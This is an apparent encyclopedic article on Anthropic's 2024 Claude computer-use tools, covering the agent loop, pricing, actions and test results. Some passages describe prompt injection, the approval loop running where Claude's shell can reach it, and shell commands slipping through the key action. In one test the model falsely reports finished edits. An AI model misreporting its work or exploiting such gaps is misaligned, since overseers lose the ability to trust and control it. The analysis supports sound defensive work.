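# Anthropic's Claude Computer Use (2024): an agent built from computer, text-editor and bash tools

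## What Anthropic released in October 2024

On 22 October 2024, the American AI company Anthropic released an upgraded version of its language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with a new feature called computer use. A developer's program could send the model a screenshot and a task in plain English, and the model would reply with the next mouse or keyboard action. The program then carried out the action and sent back a new screenshot. By repeating these steps, the model could work through a task in a browser, a spreadsheet or almost any other program.

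Anthropic released the feature as a public beta, so any developer could try it while it was unfinished. It was available through Anthropic's own programming interface and through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services that rent out models from several companies. According to Bardoliwalla (2024), in *Announcing Anthropic’s upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, the model was generally available to Vertex AI customers in the United States, and only computer use was in beta. The upgraded model cost the same as the old one. It also had the same name, which annoyed people. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024), noted that developers could tell the two apart only by the identifier they typed, which was claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 for the new model and claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 for the old one. Only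 the new model supported computer use.

Anthropic released computer use to developers first. People who chatted with Claude got the upgraded model the same day, but they could not let it control their desktops. Anthropic called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone" in its launch announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. The model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, which is far below what people manage. In an interview some weeks later, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive said that the model misclicked, that nobody could safely leave it running unattended for minutes at a time, and that this was one reason for starting with developers.

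Anthropic did not release a version for ordinary users until March 2026, when it added direct desktop control to Claude Cowork and Claude Code as a macOS-only research preview, The Decoder reported. By then the 2024 version was being phased out. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, now lists no Claude model on Bedrock that accepts the original computer tool, and the current successor in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, dated August 2026, no longer needs the request header that marks a beta feature.

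### The basic notions

A language model takes in text and produces text. Claude had also accepted images since the Claude 3 models of March 2024, so a person could give it a chart and ask what it showed. The model runs on the provider's servers. A developer's program uses it by sending an application programming interface (API) request, a structured message over the internet containing the conversation so far, any images and some settings. The answer comes back the same way, and the model can do nothing on its own except answer.

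A developer gives the model tools by listing, in the request, operations that the developer's program can carry out. The model can then reply with a tool call, a structured request for one of those operations with particular inputs, such as a click at a certain point. The program carries out the operation or rejects it, then sends back a tool result, which may be text or an image. An agent is a model that repeats this cycle, using each result to choose the next step, until the task is finished.

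AWS's *Announcing three new capabilities for the Claude 3.5 model family* (2024) includes one such request and the reply to it. The request contained a screenshot of an Ubuntu Linux desktop and the sentence "Find me a hotel in Rome." The model returned a tool call to move the mouse to a point 35 pixels from the left edge and 65 from the top, along with a line of text about using the Firefox browser it had found on the desktop. The developer's script still had to move the pointer and report back. Clicking the icon, typing a web address and completing the remaining steps would take a series of further requests.

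Those clicks land on a graphical interface, the windows, buttons and menus that a person operates with mouse and keyboard. Developers had to supply the machine it runs on. As Willison put it, "You provide the computer". Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use (beta)*, recommended a virtual machine or a container. A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. A container is lighter. It isolates a group of programs and their files but shares the core of the host's operating system. Developers can discard either one and start again, which is useful when Claude makes mistakes.

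### How earlier programs operated computers

People had been automating graphical interfaces for decades. *jRapture* (2000) recorded a person's input to a Java program and replayed it exactly, and Selenium (2004) let testers script a web browser, according to the chronology in *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024). Businesses bought "robotic process automation", which applied the same idea to office routines. These scripts found a button by its position or by its label in the underlying code, so they failed if a designer moved the button or renamed a field. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, attribute that brittleness to the scripts' inability to perceive the screen. Some later agents worked from a text description of the screen, which was the page's code on the web and could be the accessibility tree on a desktop, a list of on-screen elements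 provided for screen readers. These agents pick an element from the description and act on it, so their success depends on how complete the description is.

Researchers had also trained agents to use a mouse and keyboard directly. *Personal LLM Agents* (2024) describes World of Bits, a 2017 platform where agents had to complete web tasks with those two devices. Its successor, MiniWoB++, had small test pages that required clicking, dragging and form-filling. Many agents acted directly on elements in the code of these pages, including invisible ones. The agent in *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) used only mouse and keyboard actions, partly because its developers expected such an agent to transfer better to software with no page code to read. They trained it on human demonstrations and rewards. The agent in *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023) worked from screenshots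 and responded with raw clicks, key presses and scrolls, placing each click on a coarse grid of 32 by 32 positions. In 2024, a system called UFO used OpenAI's GPT-4 to operate Windows applications.

The idea of an agent that takes in screenshots and outputs clicks was not new in October 2024. The research agents of 2022 and 2023 already used the ordinary mouse and keyboard, so Anthropic's description of computer use as "a completely different approach to AI development" is hard to accept as it stands. Anthropic argued that developers had until then built tools to fit the model and could now fit the model to existing software.

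Anthropic's agent used a different kind of model from earlier trained agents, which were mostly small networks that learned on synthetic pages. Hu and colleagues note that those agents tended to overfit to particular layouts and could not follow complicated instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a general-purpose model that also wrote code and answered questions. According to Platformer's *The AI agents have arrived*, this use of ordinary chatbot technology set Anthropic's agent apart from those of the "dozens of companies" then working on agents. Willison highlighted a more technical novelty, the model's ability to specify a point in a screenshot. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this reliably, although Google's Gemini could already draw a box around an object in an image.

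Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "the first frontier AI model to offer computer use in public beta", a narrower claim than its rhetoric suggested. "Frontier" limits the field to the few most capable general models of the day, a group with no fixed boundary, and so excludes small research agents. "Offer" implies a feature that the model's maker supports, which excludes UFO, since its developers built it around another company's model. "Public beta" excludes whatever other laboratories were testing in private. With these three restrictions, the claim appears to be correct, since OpenAI's comparable product, Operator, followed in January 2025. The claim covers only who released such a feature first, not who invented the method or how well it worked.

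### What Anthropic disclosed about the training

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* gives the fullest account of how Claude was trained to use computers, though it is short. Anthropic built on Claude's existing abilities to use tools and interpret images. It trained the model to interpret what was happening on a screen and to operate the software there, which included teaching it to count pixels so that its clicks would land in the right place. The training used "just a few pieces of simple software", of which Anthropic named only a calculator and a text editor.

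Anthropic did not give the model internet access during training, citing safety. Amodei explained in his interview that a model's behaviour is still changing during training, and with a live connection those changes would have effects in the real world. Developers who used the beta could still connect the model's desktop to the internet, and many of the obvious uses required it.

Anthropic's researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over from those few programs to other software. They also saw the model correct itself and retry when it met an obstacle. Amodei said the model had needed "not all that much additional training", and he credited the strength of the underlying model. Anthropic's written account differs slightly, describing a great deal of trial and error before the first breakthrough and quick progress only after it. The two accounts are compatible if the research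 was long but the training that finally worked was brief. Anthropic published no figures that would show whether this was the case.

Anthropic also did not disclose what the training data for computer use consisted of. It could have been recordings of people at work, scored attempts by the model, or something else. Anthropic did not name the training method or say how many examples, programs or hours of computing it used. Its *Model Card Addendum*, the technical document for the release, defines the ability and gives test results but adds nothing about how the model acquired it. The entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, lists the data as closed and the development cost and computing power as unknown.

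Hu and colleagues attribute the system to Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic trains a model using a set of written principles, and to reinforcement learning from human feedback. That may well be accurate for Claude's training in general, but Anthropic's launch documents do not connect either technique with computer use, so the attribution is best treated as an inference.

The missing details weaken the account's most interesting claim, that the model generalized rapidly. Without a full list of the programs used in training, or a test of the same model before this training, an outsider cannot tell how much of the skill came from practice on a calculator and a text editor and how much the model already had.

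### The first users

Six companies had begun trying computer use before the announcement: Asana (software for managing work), Canva (graphic design), Cognition (an AI programming agent), DoorDash (food delivery), Replit (an online programming service) and The Browser Company (web browsers). Anthropic reported that their tasks took dozens, and sometimes hundreds, of steps.

The announcement described only Replit's project in any detail. Replit sells an AI programmer, Replit Agent, which builds applications on request, and was using Claude to develop a feature that evaluates those applications as they are being built. A model that works through the screen suits this task. Code can run without an error and still produce a page with a button that does nothing, and the direct way to find out is to open the page and press it. The Browser Company reported that the model beat every other model it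 had tried at automating work on the web, but the announcement gave no figures for this. It also gave no specific use for Asana, Canva or DoorDash, so the list is evidence of little more than early interest.

The Model Card Addendum gives two examples of the work Anthropic had in mind. In one, the user has three browser tabs open: a spreadsheet of suppliers, a search portal and a request form. The model finds that the spreadsheet lacks email addresses, looks up the first supplier in the portal and fills in the form field by field. In the other, the user asks for a café near an address in Buenos Aires with a rating of at least 4.5, but the caption describes Claude saving cafés rated above 4.3, "as instructed", so either the printed prompt is incomplete or the mismatch went unnoticed.

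### The parts of the release

Computer use consisted of three tools, which developers could include in a request together or separately, and an example environment to run them in. The computer tool let the model request screenshots, mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. The text-editor tool was for viewing, creating and changing files. The bash tool let the model request commands in a Linux shell, a text interface for giving instructions to the operating system. Anthropic published the environment as a reference implementation called computer-use-demo, a single container with an Ubuntu desktop, working code for the tools and a web page for giving the model tasks.

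## Provider-defined tools and the agent loop

Anthropic defined the interface for all three tools, but developers had to carry out every call because Anthropic had no connection to the machine that the model was operating. A tool divided in this way is a provider-defined tool, which Anthropic calls an "Anthropic-defined tool". To use one, a developer adds an entry to the request that names a dated type: computer_20241022, text_editor_20241022 or bash_20241022. Anthropic's servers then supply a description for the model to read and a schema, the formal list of inputs a call may contain. Under the rules Anthropic published in 2024, developers could not send their own description or schema for these tools.

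With a custom tool, the developer writes the interface too. For a weather tool, the developer writes a name, a description and a schema, and the developer's program runs each call just as it would run a click. Custom tools account for the vast majority of tool traffic, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. With a hosted tool, the provider also runs the code. OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which Willison contrasted with computer use on launch day, runs on machines that OpenAI supplies, so the developer only has to switch it on and read the results.

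A single request can mix provider-defined and custom tools. In one launch example, Anthropic added a weather tool to the new computer, text-editor and bash tools and asked Claude for flights from San Francisco to somewhere warmer.

### Why Anthropic fixed and dated the interface

A model can use an unfamiliar tool by reading its description, but Anthropic says it writes its own schemas because Claude does better with tools it has practised on. It optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with the exact inputs of these tools, and reports that Claude calls them more reliably and recovers from errors better than with a custom tool for the same job. Anthropic gave this explanation in 2026, without figures. The only hint of this for the 2024 tools is a warning that developers who redefined a tool under one of Anthropic's names might get worse performance, which would be consistent with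 Claude having learned to expect particular inputs from a tool called "computer".

The date in the type name lets Anthropic change an interface without breaking programs that use the old one. When Anthropic moved its examples to computer_20250124 for later models, a program written for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could keep sending computer_20241022. But on Anthropic's own API, Claude 5.5 and later models return an error for the earlier computer tools, so developers have to update their programs before switching to those models.

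Developers also could not change the wording of the tool descriptions. The computer tool's description, which Willison reprinted, says that the model has no applications menu and must click desktop icons to start programs. A developer whose desktop had a menu could not delete that sentence and could only contradict it elsewhere in the request. Developers could not remove actions from the tool's list either. To prevent right-clicks, a program had to reject each one the model requested.

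Anthropic's *Tool reference* shows that in 2026 the dated type still fixes the names, descriptions and schemas, and the developer's application still runs every call, though developers can now switch off individual actions. OpenAI has taken a looser approach. In a 2026 example, it connects its model to a developer's desktop through an ordinary function tool (its name for a custom tool), which passes Python code to the desktop to run.

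### One task from request to stop

Anthropic's documentation has used the example "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop" since the launch. In the 2024 version, the developer's first request names the model, lists the three tools, and gives the screen size as 1,024 by 768 pixels. It also includes a header, computer-use-2024-10-22, which opts in to the beta, but it doesn't include a screenshot of the desktop.

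The model should therefore start by requesting a screenshot. Its reply contains a tool call and a stop_reason field set to tool_use, which signals that the model needs the tool's result to continue. The program captures the screen of its virtual machine or container, encodes the image as text and sends it in a second request. The API keeps no state between requests, so the second must contain the whole conversation so far: the sentence about the cat, the model's reply and the new screenshot.

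Suppose the model finds a Firefox icon near the bottom of the screen. Its next reply might include this invented call:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_cat_02",
  "name": "computer",
  "input": { "action": "mouse_move", "coordinate": [388, 722] }
}
```

The program moves the pointer, captures the screen again and puts the outcome in its next request:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
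  "tool_use_id": "toolu_cat_02",
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "Pointer moved." },
    { "type": "image",
      "source": { "type": "base64", "media_type": "image/png", "data": "..." } }
  ]
}
```

The shared identifier matches each result to its call, which matters when one reply contains several calls. The result is the model's only information about what the call did. If the program cannot carry out a call, it sets the is_error field and explains the problem in text, so the model can try something else.

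The same exchange repeats as the model clicks the icon, types a search, picks a photograph and saves it, possibly by downloading the file with a shell command. Anthropic calls this repetition without user input the agent loop. The loop ends when the model replies with text and no tool call. The stop_reason field is then usually end_turn.

A reply without a tool call shows that the model has stopped, but not that it has completed the task. Anthropic warned in 2024 that Claude sometimes assumed a step had worked without checking. It suggested telling Claude to take a screenshot after each step, judge whether the step had succeeded, and try again if it had not. This makes mistakes easier to catch, but the model is still checking its own work, and each check can add another call.

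The loop can also stop because the model refuses or reaches the limit on reply length, and Anthropic advises developers to handle these cases separately. *Claude Computer Use Demo*, a Japanese walk-through of the reference implementation's code, reproduces an early version of the loop that does not check for either case and returns whenever a reply contains no tool call. That version also has no limit on the number of rounds, so a confused model could keep clicking and add to the developer's bill. Anthropic's 2026 sample code stops after ten rounds unless the developer sets another number.

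### The text that Anthropic adds to each request

When a request includes a provider-defined tool, the API generates a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) and combines it with any system prompt the developer has written. Anthropic published only the opening of the generated prompt, which says that the model can call a set of functions, that these include "access to a sandboxed computing environment", and that the model has no other way to inspect files or reach outside resources.

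The API cannot detect whether the environment is a sandbox, so the model would have received the same assurance if a developer had ignored the safety advice and connected Claude to a personal laptop.

The generated prompt took up 466 tokens at the usual setting, or 499 if the developer required the model to call a tool. Providers measure and price text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. The tool definitions added 683 tokens for the computer tool, 700 for the text-editor tool and 245 for the bash tool. At the usual setting, the prompt and all three definitions together added 2,094 input tokens to a request.

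Anthropic's current documentation describes the computer tool's schema as built into the model, which probably means that the model was trained on it. Those extra token charges indicate that the servers still write a definition into every prompt, which would be unnecessary if the schema were literally built in. The overhead has also grown, from 1,149 tokens for the computer tool and its system prompt in 2024 to about 4,500 for the equivalent pair in 2026.

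The reference implementation had a longer system prompt, which developers paid for in addition to the 2,094 tokens. Durner reprinted it in *Anthropic Computer Use*. It includes the date, a description of the Ubuntu machine, and advice that seems to respond to problems found in testing. If Firefox shows a start-up wizard, for instance, the model should ignore it and not even click "skip this step". Anthropic encouraged developers to adapt the prompt to their own machines, and this was the main place where they could compensate for tool descriptions they couldn't edit.

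### What a long task cost

Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens. Over a task of 50 calls, the fixed overhead is 104,700 tokens, or about 31 cents. Output tokens cost $15 per million, but a click takes perhaps a hundred tokens, so the replies add little to the cost.

Screenshots are the expensive part. Anthropic's rule at the time was to divide the number of pixels by 750, which gives about 1,050 tokens for a screen of 1,024 by 768. (The 2026 formula counts 28-pixel squares and gives 1,036.) Since every request repeats the conversation, the developer pays for the same screenshot again on each later call. If every result includes one screenshot, the first request contains none, the second contains one and the fiftieth contains 49. The total is

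0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49 = (50 × 49) / 2 = 1,225 screenshots.

At 1,050 tokens each, the screenshots add up to about 1.29 million input tokens, or $3.86. A task with *n* calls sends *n*(*n* − 1)/2 screenshots, so one with twice as many calls costs about four times as much.

Some of Anthropic's first partners had tasks that ran to hundreds of steps. The images for a 200-call task would cost about $63, but the task would fail before reaching the last call. That request would contain 199 screenshots, or about 209,000 tokens, and the model could take in at most 200,000 tokens at once (its context window), so a program for long tasks had to discard some of the content.

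The reference implementation let developers choose how many recent screenshots to keep. The table shows what several policies would cost over the same 50 calls, counting only images.

| Treatment of old screenshots | Screenshots sent | Image tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of them | 1,225 | 1,286,250 | $3.86 |
| Keep three, but remove older ones ten at a time | 345 | 362,250 | $1.09 |
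| Keep only the last three | 144 | 151,200 | $0.45 |
| Keep all of them, with caching | 1,225 | 1,286,250 | $0.56 |

The early loop in *Claude Computer Use Demo* worked as in the second row. When set to keep three screenshots, it let them accumulate to 13 and then removed ten. Its programmers removed screenshots in batches to suit prompt caching, in which the provider stores the part of a prompt it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. The stored part can be reused only while the start of the prompt stays identical, so deleting an old screenshot on every call would repeatedly invalidate the cache from that point on. But this early version never enabled caching, so a developer who used it paid more than twice as much as under a strict three-screenshot rule and got no discount.

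A later revision, still for the October 2024 model, turned on caching for requests sent directly to Anthropic. It marked the three most recent results as points to cache up to and kept a fourth marker for the tools and system prompt. It also removed screenshots in batches of 50 instead of ten, so a 50-call task would lose none. In a code comment, one of the programmers wondered whether breaking the cache was ever worth it.

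On these figures, removing old screenshots was hardly worthwhile for a task of this length. Reading from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price, as Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) also notes, and writing to it cost a quarter more than normal input. If every request arrives before the cache expires, the images in the 50-call task cost about 56 cents. That is 11 cents more than keeping only three screenshots, but the model can still refer to all the earlier ones. Caching doesn't reduce the space screenshots take up in the context window, so a task of several hundred calls still requires removing some of them.

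### What the model loses with old screenshots

The early loop deleted older screenshots on the assumption that they become less useful as a task goes on. This is usually right, because the latest screenshot shows the current state of the screen. It can fail in tasks like the supplier form from Anthropic's launch examples, where a model might read an email address on one page, go through several others, and need the address after the program has deleted the image. Unless the model wrote the address in a reply, which stays in the conversation, it has to go back and look again.

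As of 2026, Anthropic suggests keeping the last three screenshots by default and replacing older ones with a short placeholder, 25 at a time. It considers this enough for tasks of up to about 50 actions. For longer tasks it adds compaction, in which a model writes a summary to replace the earlier conversation. The example settings trigger compaction at 150,000 input tokens, and the summary must preserve all the user's instructions word for word.

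A summary made by compaction can record things the model saw but never wrote down, such as which items it had finished and which approaches had failed. This is a better argument for compaction than one that Anthropic gives, which is that the original instructions disappear along with the old screenshots. Anthropic's sample code removes only the images, so instructions that the user typed would survive.

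Anthropic now advises developers using its newest models not to delete screenshots from their own copy of the conversation. These models keep a record of their reasoning between calls, and removing an earlier image invalidates the reasoning that came after it. Anthropic recommends shrinking the images instead and letting its servers clear old results. In 2024, managing old screenshots was entirely up to the developer's program, but Anthropic's servers now do part of that work.

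### Speed

The loop is slow because it is sequential. Before each decision, the program has to send the conversation, wait for the model to process it, carry out the action, give the screen time to change and capture it again. If one round took five seconds, 50 rounds would take more than four minutes. Anthropic recommended the 2024 release for work where speed did not matter, such as gathering information in the background or testing software, and its current documentation gives the same advice.

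The model saves time by returning several actions in one reply, since only the last may need a new screenshot. In 2024, the reference implementation's prompt already included an instruction to do this, and its loop could run every call in a reply. Anthropic made it a standard part of the tool in 2026. In Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, a customer that automates work in healthcare and insurance systems reports that its longest claims workflow fell from 32 minutes to 13, and that cost per task fell by about 30% across the workflows it tested. These are a customer's figures in a product announcement, and they don't show how much of the saving came from using fewer calls. A large saving would still be expected if waiting for the model took up most of the time.

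### Where a developer can record or stop an action

This design is slow, but it helps with oversight because every action passes through the developer's program, which can record a request, refuse it, or hold it until a person decides.

The reference implementation used only the first possibility. The early loop passed each part of the model's reply to a display function before running any tool, and passed each result to a second function afterwards. A developer could use those two points to keep a complete log. Between them, the loop ran whatever the model had requested, so anyone who wanted an approval step had to add one.

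The developer is also responsible for keeping a log. According to Anthropic, the developer's environment captures and stores the screenshots and actions of a session. Anthropic receives the images to process each request, and separate rules govern how long it retains the data.

Deciding which actions to stop is harder than recording them. In 2024 Anthropic advised developers to have a person confirm decisions with real consequences and anything that required consent, such as making a payment or accepting terms of service. But a program that receives a request to click at a certain point cannot determine whether the button there is "Cancel" or "Buy now" without interpreting the screenshot, which is the difficult job the developer gave to the model in the first place. A simple check can do little. Anthropic's 2026 sample for validating actions, for example, tests only whether the coordinates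 of a left click fall within the screen.

Asking a person to approve every action avoids the problem but is tedious. If saving one picture of a cat took fifty confirmations, the user would do better to save it by hand. Anthropic still offers this option in its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, whose permissions guide describes a manual mode that pauses before each action. For developers who build on Claude Code, Anthropic provides a more selective function, canUseTool, which runs when Claude requests a tool that no earlier rule has approved. The program can then show the proposed inputs to the user, who allows or rejects the call. When a reply contains several actions, Anthropic now advises checking before each one, because the model might complete a whole purchase in a single turn.

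Prompt injection occurs when the model mistakes text on a page or in an image for an instruction from the user. Anthropic says the most effective defence is to have a person confirm irreversible steps, but it gives no measurements to support this ranking. It has also added classifiers that scan what the tools return and, when they detect a likely injection, steer the model to check with the user. As of May 2026, these ran automatically only for developers who used the official computer tool, and those who had replaced it with their own click and screenshot tools had to ask for access. The official tool therefore now has a safety benefit, in addition to the model being trained to use it.

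Anthropic acknowledges in its instructions for the reference implementation that the loop runs inside the same container that Claude controls. Because Claude has a shell in that container, a mistaken or malicious command could interfere with the program that is supposed to block it. A developer who depends on an approval step should run the loop where the model's commands cannot reach it.

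## The computer tool's ten actions

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could request ten actions through the computer tool. Each tool call named one of them in a field called `action`. The only other fields were `text`, for what to type or press, and `coordinate`, a position in pixels from the left and top edges of the screen. *The Dawn of GUI Agent* (Hu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024), a study of the model on Windows and macOS, reprinted the full schema. The table lists the ten actions and the commands that the reference implementation ran for them. Most of the commands used xdotool, a Linux program that simulates mouse and keyboard input.

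| Action | Input | Effect | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | text, such as "Return" or "ctrl+s" | Presses and releases a key or combination | `xdotool key -- ctrl+s` |
| type | text | Types the text | `xdotool type --delay 12 -- 'hello'` |
| mouse_move | coordinate | Moves the pointer there | `xdotool mousemove --sync 388 722` |
| left_click | none | Clicks where the pointer is | `xdotool click 1` |
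| left_click_drag | coordinate | Drags from the pointer's position to the coordinate | `xdotool mousedown 1 mousemove --sync 600 300 mouseup 1` |
| right_click | none | Clicks the right button | `xdotool click 3` |
| middle_click | none | Clicks the middle button | `xdotool click 2` |
| double_click | none | Clicks the left button twice | `xdotool click --repeat 2 --delay 500 1` |
| screenshot | none | Returns an image of the screen | `gnome-screenshot` or `scrot` |
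| cursor_position | none | Returns the pointer's position as text | `xdotool getmouselocation --shell` |

These commands are in a copy of Anthropic's original file, computer.py, on Glama, a website for AI developers. The copy is probably faithful, because a macOS adaptation dated the day after the launch, also on Glama (2024), has the same typing settings.

### How a tool call became a keystroke or a click

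The type action split the text into blocks of 50 characters and ran a separate xdotool command for each block. xdotool paused for 12 milliseconds between characters, so a full block took about 0.6 seconds and a 1,000-character message took about 12 seconds.

The program put quotation marks around text to be typed, which kept the shell from reading it as a command, but it didn't do this for the key action. The model could therefore press a key several times in one call by repeating its name, as in `Page_Down Page_Down Page_Down`, although the schema described only a single key or combination. A key call containing a semicolon and a shell command would also have run that command. This added little risk when Claude already had the bash tool, but if a developer withheld that tool to keep Claude away from the shell, Claude could still have run shell commands through the key action.

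After seven of the ten actions, the program waited two seconds for the screen to settle and then captured it. The type and screenshot actions captured the screen without waiting, and cursor_position returned only text. These pauses added 100 seconds to a task with 50 clicks and key presses.

The two-second delay is a compromise because a page that takes four seconds to load will still be blank or half drawn in the screenshot. The tool had no wait action. In the description that Willison reprinted, Anthropic told the model to take successive screenshots when a program was slow. For one task, Hu, Ouyang and colleagues asked the model to find an app in Apple's App Store. The model wrote that it would wait a moment for the results, but it could only request another screenshot, and the extra round trip served as the wait.

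For a double click, xdotool left half a second between the two clicks, about the longest gap that many desktops accept. On some systems, a program might therefore have treated them as two single clicks.

### Clicks and drags began at the pointer

None of the click actions took a coordinate, so to press a button the model had to call mouse_move with the button's position and then left_click. If it passed a coordinate to a click action, the reference implementation returned an error.

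The separate mouse_move step let the model check whether the pointer was on the button before clicking, because the program included the pointer in its screenshots. In the tool's description, Anthropic asked the model to aim for the centre of an element and, if a click had no effect, to adjust the pointer until its tip was on the target. Moving without clicking also let the model open menus that appear when the pointer rests on them.

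But separating the mouse move from the click made clicking expensive. Suppose a task takes 25 clicks, the developer keeps every screenshot without caching, and each screenshot uses 1,050 tokens at the 2024 price. If the model moves in one reply and clicks in the next, the task takes 50 calls and the images cost $3.86. If it returns both actions in one reply, the task takes 25 replies, but each still produces two screenshots, and the images cost $1.89. If the click could include its own coordinate, each reply would produce one screenshot, and the images would cost about $0.95.

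A drag took only one coordinate, for its end point. xdotool pressed the left button wherever the pointer was, moved the pointer to the given position and released the button. To select a sentence, the model first had to move the pointer to the start of the sentence. Otherwise, the drag started from wherever the model had last clicked. The model could check the starting point in the latest screenshot or get it with cursor_position, which used far fewer tokens than an image.

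The pointer also jumped from the start of the drag to the end. When a person drags something, the pointer passes through the points in between, and a program that relies on this movement may not respond to a jump. The model couldn't pause partway through a drag either, for example to hold a file over a folder until the folder opened.

### A flipbook instead of a video

Anthropic compared Claude's view of the screen to a flipbook. The model received a series of still images, so it could miss anything that appeared only briefly between them.

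The reference implementation waited two seconds after a click before capturing the screen, so the screenshot would miss an error message that appeared after clicking "Save" and disappeared within that time. The model might then continue as if it had saved the file. Requesting an extra screenshot in the same reply would not have helped, because the program finished the click's wait before starting the next call.

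The model saw a message unrelated to its own click, such as a chat notification, only if a screenshot happened to capture it. If the program takes a screenshot every five seconds, a two-second notification that appears at a random moment has a 2 in 5 chance of being captured.

Developers could shorten the wait, which was a setting in their own copy of the program. A shorter wait catches more of these brief messages but also produces more screenshots of half-loaded pages. Anthropic's 2026 sample code waits half a second after a click.

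### What the list left out

The 2024 tool had no actions for scrolling, waiting, triple-clicking, holding down a key, or pressing and releasing a mouse button separately. Other researchers already used such actions. OSWorld's action list, which *SCUBA* (2025) reprints for a benchmark of tasks in Salesforce's business software, includes scrolling, triple clicks, and separate press and release actions for keys and mouse buttons. *Agent S* (2024), an agent framework published the same month as Claude's computer use, had scroll and wait actions and could hold keys while clicking.

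xdotool was not the obstacle. On the kind of Linux desktop that Anthropic used, a turn of the mouse wheel counts as a click of the fourth or fifth button, so the reference implementation could have scrolled with a small change to its click command. The length of the tool's definition was not the obstacle either. When Anthropic added six actions in January 2025, the definition grew from 683 tokens to 735, according to Anthropic's own figures. The difference is about a twentieth of one screenshot.

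Anthropic's launch documents did not explain the omissions. The company may have wanted a short list of actions that the model could learn well, but this is a guess, and the difficulties with dragging count against it.

If a developer also supplied the bash tool, the model could work around some of these gaps. It could run the sleep command to wait, or call xdotool directly to turn the mouse wheel, though Anthropic recommended scrolling with the keyboard.

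### Long pages, spreadsheets and dropdowns

Hu, Ouyang and colleagues gave the model 20 tasks in 12 programs and websites, and it completed 16. The researchers chose the tasks and judged the results themselves, so 80% is not a general success rate. All four failures involved scrolling or selecting something, which the tool's actions supported poorly.

The model could reach the bottom of a long page by pressing Page Down repeatedly or, in most browsers, by pressing End once. In its documentation for the 2024 release, Anthropic acknowledged that scrolling was unreliable and suggested Page Up and Page Down. Page Down worked in Apple Music, where the model was looking for a chart called "Singapore Top 100". The model pressed the key, took a screenshot, didn't find the chart, pressed the key again, and found the chart in the next screenshot.

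Page Down works less well when a screen has several areas that scroll. A mouse wheel normally scrolls the area under the pointer, but Page Down scrolls the area with keyboard focus, which may be a different one. On the Fox Sports website, the model needed the Formula 1 entry further down a navigation panel. It clicked "More", did not see the entry, and went to the "Account" tab, where a login prompt appeared. The researchers classed this as a planning error, which seems fair, since the model didn't try Page Down. But the lack of a scroll action also made the correct plan harder to carry out, and a single case can't show how much this contributed.

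Selecting a range of spreadsheet cells requires even more precision, because the model has to drag from the first cell to the last and get both positions right. The researchers asked for the total of a budget column in Excel whose figures were in cells D6 to D16. The model dragged over C6 to C15, so it added up the wrong column and left out a row. It then explained its formula without mentioning either mistake.

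Anthropic warned that mouse clicks in spreadsheets were unreliable and recommended the arrow keys. Holding Shift while pressing an arrow key extends a selection by one cell, and the model could send this through the tool as a key combination. It could also have typed `=SUM(D6:D16)` without selecting any cells. Using the keyboard prevents only misplaced clicks, so if the model had misread the column letters, it would still have typed the wrong range.

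The model did well in two other Excel tasks where it relied mostly on key presses. In one, it copied the names and prices of two monitors from Amazon, pressing Tab to move between columns. In the other, it opened the find-and-replace window with Ctrl+H and changed 190 dollar signs to "SGD".

The lack of a triple-click action probably contributed to one of the failures in Word. The model was asked to replace the name "Janna Gardner" on a résumé with "Sonnet". It double-clicked the name, which selected only "Gardner", and typed over it. It then replaced only part of the phone number and reported that both changes were complete. A triple click selects a whole paragraph in Word, so it would have selected the full name if the paragraph contained nothing else. The model could also have selected the line by pressing Home and then Shift+End.

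Dropdowns are awkward because the model has to open the list and look at a new screenshot before it can see the options and choose one. In the 2024 version this took two mouse moves and two clicks, and a long list might also need scrolling. Anthropic advised prompting the model to use keyboard shortcuts for both dropdowns and scrollbars. In many forms, a user can move to the field with Tab, type the first letters of an option and press Enter.

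The model handled short lists more easily. It changed a Word document to A3 by choosing the paper size from a menu with the mouse. On Apple's website, it used the search box instead of the menus to find a computer display. The researchers considered this efficient because the menus would have required hovering and scrolling.

### A drag action without a reliable drag

The computer tool had an action called left_click_drag at launch, although Anthropic's launch post listed dragging and zooming among the everyday actions that Claude "can't yet attempt".

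Taken literally, the statement was wrong. In tests that Hu, Ouyang and colleagues published the following month, the model selected the triangle shape in PowerPoint and dragged to draw one below the slide's title. Two other drags failed. One was the Excel selection. In the other, the model tried to select a bulleted list in PowerPoint to turn the bullets into numbers, but the drag missed some of the text.

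Anthropic probably meant that Claude could not drag reliably. These three cases fit that reading. A drag that draws a triangle on a mostly empty slide can begin and end almost anywhere, while one that selects text goes wrong if either end is off by a few characters. xdotool's jumping pointer does not explain the failures, because the researchers ran the model's actions through their own program, and the example drag in their paper lasts two seconds.

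Listing an action therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. The schema ensures only that the model can send a drag request in a form that the developer's program can process. To drag successfully, the model also has to recognize when a drag is needed, put the pointer at the right starting point, choose the right end point, and notice if the selection is incomplete. Anthropic did not disclose whether the model's training included any drags, so it may have had no practice, or it may have practised and learned poorly.

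The tool had no zoom action, but the model could enlarge most web pages by pressing Ctrl and the plus key.

### What later versions added

Anthropic has kept all ten of the original actions and added seven more.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
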